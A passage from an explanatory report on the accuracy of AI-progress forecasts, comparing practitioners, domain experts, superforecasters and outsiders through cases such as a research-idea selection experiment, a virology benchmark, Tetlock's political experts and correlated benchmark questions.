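A language model could have an unfair advantage if it had already read the results, so the team made sure each test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out any results.

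A smaller test gave the best protection against leaks because it used ideas that nobody had put online. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model chose correctly in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is only weak evidence that the model does better than chance.

The model's lead over the researchers is uncertain too, because it amounts to only seven pairs. The researchers judged so few pairs that their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. But the model also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which chance cannot explain. No researchers judged the full set, so their accuracy on it is unknown.

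Most of the improvement came from the extra training, which showed the model thousands of past choices along with their outcomes, more feedback than any researcher gets in a career. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full set, even with the search tool, and other leading models did little better. General knowledge of machine learning was not enough for either the researchers or the models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that this kind of training also let much smaller models beat leading ones.

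The test conditions may have understated the researchers' skill. They received a flat $50 regardless of accuracy, and in their own work they could run a quick trial before committing to an idea. The test was harder for the model in one way, because it had to judge each pair twice, with the order reversed, and got no credit if its two answers disagreed. The study included no outsiders, but random guessing would have matched the researchers' majority vote.

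People who fail at this task may still forecast the field well. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas and each has a 10% chance of working. Even if nobody can tell which ones will work, the total will usually be between 7 and 13. Progress over several years depends on such totals, which is one reason trend lines can work when judgements about single ideas do not. Failure at this task is more troubling for practitioners who adjust a trend because they believe in a particular new method. Steinhardt's successful adjustment in 2022 relied instead on methods that already existed.

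### A troubleshooting test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it has 322 multiple-choice questions, and 57 expert virologists helped to develop it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI's progress on such tests, including when AI would match a top-performing team of virologists.

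Both groups expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level in April 2025, so the forecasts were at least five years too late. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biology.

The biologists had practical knowledge of the test's subject, but the institute had not recruited them for knowledge of machine learning. The group also included biosecurity specialists, who may work on policy and never handle a virus. Those who did know laboratory work understood how long people take to learn it, but that may have been a poor guide to how soon a model could answer written questions about it. Christiano thought he had made a similar mistake about olympiad mathematics.

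The superforecasters lacked the biologists' laboratory knowledge but made the same error. They could not look up the trend as they usually do, because the test was new and had no past scores to extend. The experts and superforecasters were in effect guessing how good existing models already were. Seeing a few current scores might have improved their forecasts more than knowing more about virology or forecasting.

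The institute did not ask a separate group of machine learning practitioners, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better. The AI Digest survey hints that experience with AI was not enough. Most of its participants had some experience, but they too thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its danger rating for biology and related fields. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to participants not expecting models to meaningfully help people without expertise.

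The experts' five-year error on one question about a written test does not justify subtracting five years from their other forecasts. Doing well on that test does not show that a model can guide a beginner through real laboratory work. Forecasts about laboratory work could instead be too optimistic, as the forecasts for the programming trial were. The developers and experts in that trial had seen models do well on coding benchmarks and expected too much of them in a real project.

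## Why hands-on experience helps on some questions and not on others

Familiarity with the work helped the programmers in METR's trial a little, but the biology experts were still off by five years about the virology test. Other forecasts that can now be checked show equally mixed results. In the table, "too slow" means that people expected less progress than occurred, or expected it later, and "too fast" means the opposite.

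| Question type and case | Time ahead | Who took part | Direction of error | Who came closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology: powered flight, 1901 | 2 years | Wilbur Wright (builder); Lord Kelvin | Too slow | Wright |
| New technology: power from the atom, 1933 | 18 years | Rutherford (experimenter); Szilard | Rutherford too slow | Szilard |
| Game milestone: chess champion, 1957 | 40 years | Simon and Newell (AI builders); Dreyfus (philosopher) | Builders too fast, Dreyfus too slow | Depends on the period |
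| Game milestone: Go, 2014 | 2 years | Coulom (program builder); trend lines | Coulom too slow | Trend lines |
| Employment: radiologists, 2016 | 5 to 10 years | Hinton (practitioner); three economists | Hinton too fast | Economists |
| Many milestones: 32 narrow tasks, 2016 | 5.5 years | Machine learning researchers | Right about the pace, poor on the order | No outsiders took part |
| Scenario: AI up to 2026, written in 2021 | 1 to 5 years | Kokotajlo (theorist) | Slightly too slow on technology | No matching rival |
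| Single milestone: olympiad gold, 2021 | 4 years | Christiano (practitioner); Yudkowsky (theorist) | Both too slow | Yudkowsky |
| Benchmark scores: MATH and MMLU, 2021 | 10 months | Hypermind forecasters | Too slow | No practitioners registered forecasts |
| Benchmark scores: MATH and MMLU, 2022 | 1 year | Steinhardt (practitioner); Metaculus; Hypermind | Hypermind too slow on MMLU | Metaculus, just ahead of Steinhardt |
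| AI results in the 2022 tournament | 2 to 3 years | Domain experts; superforecasters | Both too slow | Domain experts |
| Green technology in the 2022 tournament | 2 years | Domain experts; superforecasters | Both too fast | Superforecasters |
| Benchmark scores: AI Digest survey for 2025 | 1 year | 421 people who follow AI | Mostly close | No comparison by experience |
| Hard coding problems and task length, 2025–26 | Up to 1 year | Panel experts (under half practitioners); superforecasters; public | All too slow | Experts and superforecasters nearly level |
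| Famous mathematics problem, 2024–25 | 1 to 2 years | Machine learning researchers; mathematicians; Hassabis; others | Mostly too slow | Hassabis (company leader) |
| AI's share of new code, 2025 | 3 to 12 months | Amodei (company leader) | Too fast | No matching rival |
| Experiment: AI coding tools, 2025 | Existing tools | Machine learning experts; economists; developers | All expected savings, but AI cost time | Developers, though "no change" beat them |
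| Experiment: pairs of research ideas | Existing results | 25 researchers; specially trained GPT-4.1 | Researchers no better than chance | GPT-4.1 |
| Virology test, 2025 | Months | Biology and biosecurity experts; superforecasters | Both too slow | Neither |

Few of these cases are clean tests of practitioners against outsiders. Sizeable groups of both answered the same questions only in the trial of coding tools and the monthly panel, and in each case the two groups gave almost the same answers. Explanations of when experience helps therefore rest mostly on individual cases.

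### What practitioners know

The simplest advantage of hands-on experience is seeing results early. One forecaster knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did. Demis Hassabis, who came closest on the Millennium Prize Problems, was talking about his own company's work. But this advantage doesn't last long, and access to OpenAI's unreleased work did not help Alex Wei foresee olympiad gold. Outsiders can also use an insider's knowledge, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland did with Hassabis's statement.

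Practitioners may also know which obstacles ordinary engineering can overcome. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call progress that comes from hard work and money "grind", and contrast it with progress that needs a new idea. They argue that people forecast grind fairly well but can hardly forecast new ideas. Jacob Steinhardt's minimum of 74.2% for MMLU was a forecast of grind, since he got it by combining two published methods. The mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 understood what was holding AI back, but none suggested reinforcement learning as a solution.

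It is hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs insight. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of one that does, and took its age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude fourteen years later, decades earlier than surveyed machine learning researchers had expected AI to solve such a problem.

People in the field also know how hard companies work to raise particular scores. In the AI Digest survey, some participants said that companies tune their models for SWE-Bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, and assign staff to raise that score. Epoch AI thinks they were broadly right, but the median forecast was still too high. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, participants who forecast 1.2 or more tended to expect heavy tuning. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that included the actual result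 of 1.13, relied more on past rates of improvement. Past trends already include the effect of tuning, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds something for tuning may be counting it twice.

### How the same experience can mislead

Watching a system fail every day probably isn't the main reason practitioners underestimate progress. It may make success hard to imagine, and Wilbur Wright's fifty-year estimate did come after a bad season of gliding. But if it were the main reason, people who see fewer failures should expect faster progress, and the public usually expected less than the panel's experts did. METR's programmers also saw plenty of failures and still believed that AI was saving them time.

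Practitioners' narrow expertise is a more convincing explanation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) call expertise "fractionated" when professionals are reliable at some of their tasks and unreliable at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton understood how software reads images but not how hospitals decide whom to hire, and Paul Christiano had built language models but not systems that prove theorems.

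Matching the specialist to the question may not be enough, though. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, experts did no better inside their own area than outside it, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

Practitioners also risk reasoning from one project instead of from how long similar projects have taken. Armstrong and Sotala note that managers often estimate a project's length well if they are not directly involved in it. Someone inside a project thinks about the planned steps and tends to forget the usual delays. This may be why Simon and Newell expected a computer to become chess champion so soon. People can also generalise too much from one model, as Redwood Research's forecaster may have done after GPT-5 and Epoch AI's analyst did after o3.

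Past rates can also be misleading, because rates can change. The panel forecast that the Millennium Prize Problems would be solved at close to the historical rate, just before AI increased that rate.

Some people have commercial or career reasons to predict fast progress, or just to make forecasts that are unusual. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, cite research on private-sector economic forecasters, who have an incentive to lean towards optimism or pessimism so that they stand out. Dario Amodei's and Sam Altman's dates were too early, which fits this explanation. But industry staff on the monthly panel, who could win prizes for accuracy, gave much the same forecasts as economists.

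Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Practitioners also get little scored feedback on their forecasts, because they seldom write down a probability before seeing an experimental result and check it afterwards. Steinhardt, who had practised doing this, gave almost the same median forecast as the 2022 tournament's AI experts for the best MATH score in 2024, but his 95th percentile was a score of 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. A year later, the Metaculus crowd's forecast implied a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he attributes the difference mainly to practice, because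 most novices make their ranges too narrow.

Weather forecasters get this kind of practice every day, making explicit predictions and soon learning whether they were right. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) rank them among the best-calibrated professionals researchers have studied. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar practice for AI, with frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and a record of how each type of forecaster does. However, practice at stating probabilities does not teach anyone how fast a particular technology moves. Superforecasters had already had plenty of scored practice, mostly on geopolitics, and they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than the domain experts did.

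### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often right. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that expert judgement should be trusted only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

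An experienced fire commander may sense that a building is about to collapse, because burning buildings give early signs and the commander has seen many fires. A share trader is much less likely to develop such a sense, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. The expert's confidence is not a good guide to accuracy in either case. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

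Some of a practitioner's daily work probably meets both conditions. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs should be able to recognise the early signs of a bad one, because the signs recur and the outcome soon follows. None of the studies in the table included forecasts like this, so they may have left out the questions on which experience helps most.

The METR programmers are the closest example. They knew their projects well and were fairly good at judging which tasks suited AI. But they had little chance to learn how much time AI saved them overall, and they got that wrong.

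The 25 researchers in the experiment did no better than chance at choosing between research ideas, although this seems like a skill they should develop with practice. One reason may be that a researcher who drops every unpromising idea never finds out which of them would have worked. Kahneman and Klein describe a worse situation, a "wicked" environment, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A company leader who predicts that AI will write most of the firm's code, then tells staff to use it, could similarly become overconfident.

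Hands-on experience should help more with forecasting benchmark scores, because they often follow a regular curve and the results arrive within months. But outsiders can read the same curve, so practitioners have only a small advantage.

Forecasts of human-level AI meet neither condition. Nobody has seen such a system arrive, and a forecaster may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was right.

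### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study is the largest test of expert forecasters in a field with few reliable cues. Over almost twenty years, he asked 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics to forecast events such as elections and changes in economic growth. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Gardner and Tetlock report about 28,000 predictions, while Tschoegl and Armstrong report 82,361. The larger figure is presumably a count of individual probabilities, since each question typically had three possible outcomes.

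The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Knowledge still helped somewhat, since a comparison group of undergraduates did far worse than the experts. But experts barely outperformed well-informed people from outside the field, if at all. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that an earlier review of about a dozen small studies also found that expertise beyond a low threshold did not improve forecasts.

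According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the study was unfair to the experts because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. If he had included easy questions or absurd options, the experts would have beaten random guessing by much more. This objection doesn't explain why they did worse than the simple rule, which was scored on the same questions.

Style of thinking mattered more than qualifications. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who draw on many sources and doubt grand theories. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more readily. After a surprise, they moved their forecasts 59% as far as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved theirs only 19% as far.

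Yann LeCun argues like a hedgehog when he says language models must fail on long answers, because he derives a firm limit from one principle. Other practitioners are more like foxes, so occupation alone is a poor guide. Hedgehogs are more useful in a group than individually. The average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out, while the average fox forecast beat about 70% of foxes. The average forecast of famous AI researchers who contradict one another might therefore be reasonable, even if few of them are worth following individually.

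Tetlock's results may not fully apply to AI. Kahneman and Klein conclude from them that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because history depends on too many accidents. Benchmark scores have been far more regular than revolutions and wars. Questions about regulation, employment or public opinion are more like the political questions Tetlock studied. In the AI Digest survey, the median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

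### Do experts and non-experts predict different dates?

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is a common source for the claim that AI experts predict AI no better than anyone else. They examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, and compared the 62 they took to be from experts with the 33 from non-experts. The two sets looked almost identical. In each, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Many of the 15 predictions that had already failed had also put it 16 to 25 years away.

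Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. An expert who gave reasons for a prediction could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

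AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by the work they did and found that the groups predicted very different dates. The table gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000, from *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Futurists | 2031 |
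| Everyone else | 2101 |

The last two groups had only about six people each, so their medians are unreliable. Neither the original analysis nor the corrected one measured accuracy, since most of the predicted dates are still in the future. The corrected figures show only that people closer to the work expected AI sooner.

### Who enters the field

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations for the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may know more, they may be too optimistic about their own projects, or people who already expected AI soon may have been more likely to go into AGI research.

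Self-selection could make practitioners' forecasts differ from outsiders' even if nobody learned anything on the job. Suppose half of all students expect human-level AI in 20 years and half expect it in 60, and those who expect it sooner are three times as likely to enter the field. Three-quarters of those who enter will then expect it in 20 years, so the average forecast will be 30 years in the field, compared with 40 among all students.

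Grace found that the three explanations would produce patterns too similar to tell apart. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts also concedes that greater knowledge could explain the gap, but thinks AI researchers' dates are probably too early, perhaps by decades.

Moving researchers' dates later to correct for self-selection would have made several recent forecasts worse, because surveyed machine learning researchers were already far too cautious about mathematics and programming. Self-selection may still happen, but some other bias must have outweighed it on those questions. Self-selection may also affect who joins a study, as it may have in the 2022 tournament.

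### Ten questions that amount to one

Most scored forecasts about AI concern the years since 2021, when progress was unusually fast. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress, for good reasons or bad, would look skilled in that period. Asking more questions does little to solve this problem if the answers all depend on how fast AI advances overall.

Suppose that half of all years are fast for AI and half are slow, and nobody can tell in advance which kind is coming. Each of ten benchmarks has a 95% chance of beating its trend in a fast year and a 5% chance in a slow one. Every year, an optimist gives each benchmark a 70% chance and a sceptic gives it 30%.

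In a fast year, the optimist's average Brier score will be about 0.11 and the sceptic's about 0.47, and the optimist will probably score better on at least nine of the ten questions. If the questions were independent, with even odds on each, this would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. Because the questions all depend on the same year, it happens by luck 46% of the time. In a slow year the scores are reversed, and over many years both average 0.29, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

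Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative about an average. If every pair of n questions has the same correlation ρ, it is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this example the correlation is 0.81, so ten questions from the same year are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A hundred questions from that year would still be worth only about 1.2. Ten questions from each of two unrelated years would be worth about 2.4, so waiting another year adds far more information than writing ninety extra questions.

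Nobody has measured the correlation between forecasting errors on real benchmarks, and it may be lower than 0.81. But Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of computer use, are quite correlated with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If they do, forecasting errors on those benchmarks are probably correlated too.

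Even in this period, expecting fast AI progress did not always make forecasts more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts for 2025, but they were no more accurate than other respondents.

Within a single period of fast progress, a fairer test is to ask forecasters which benchmarks or tasks will advance most, because general optimism raises every forecast and doesn't help them get the order right. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did poorly on this test, while METR's programmers did better with their own tasks.
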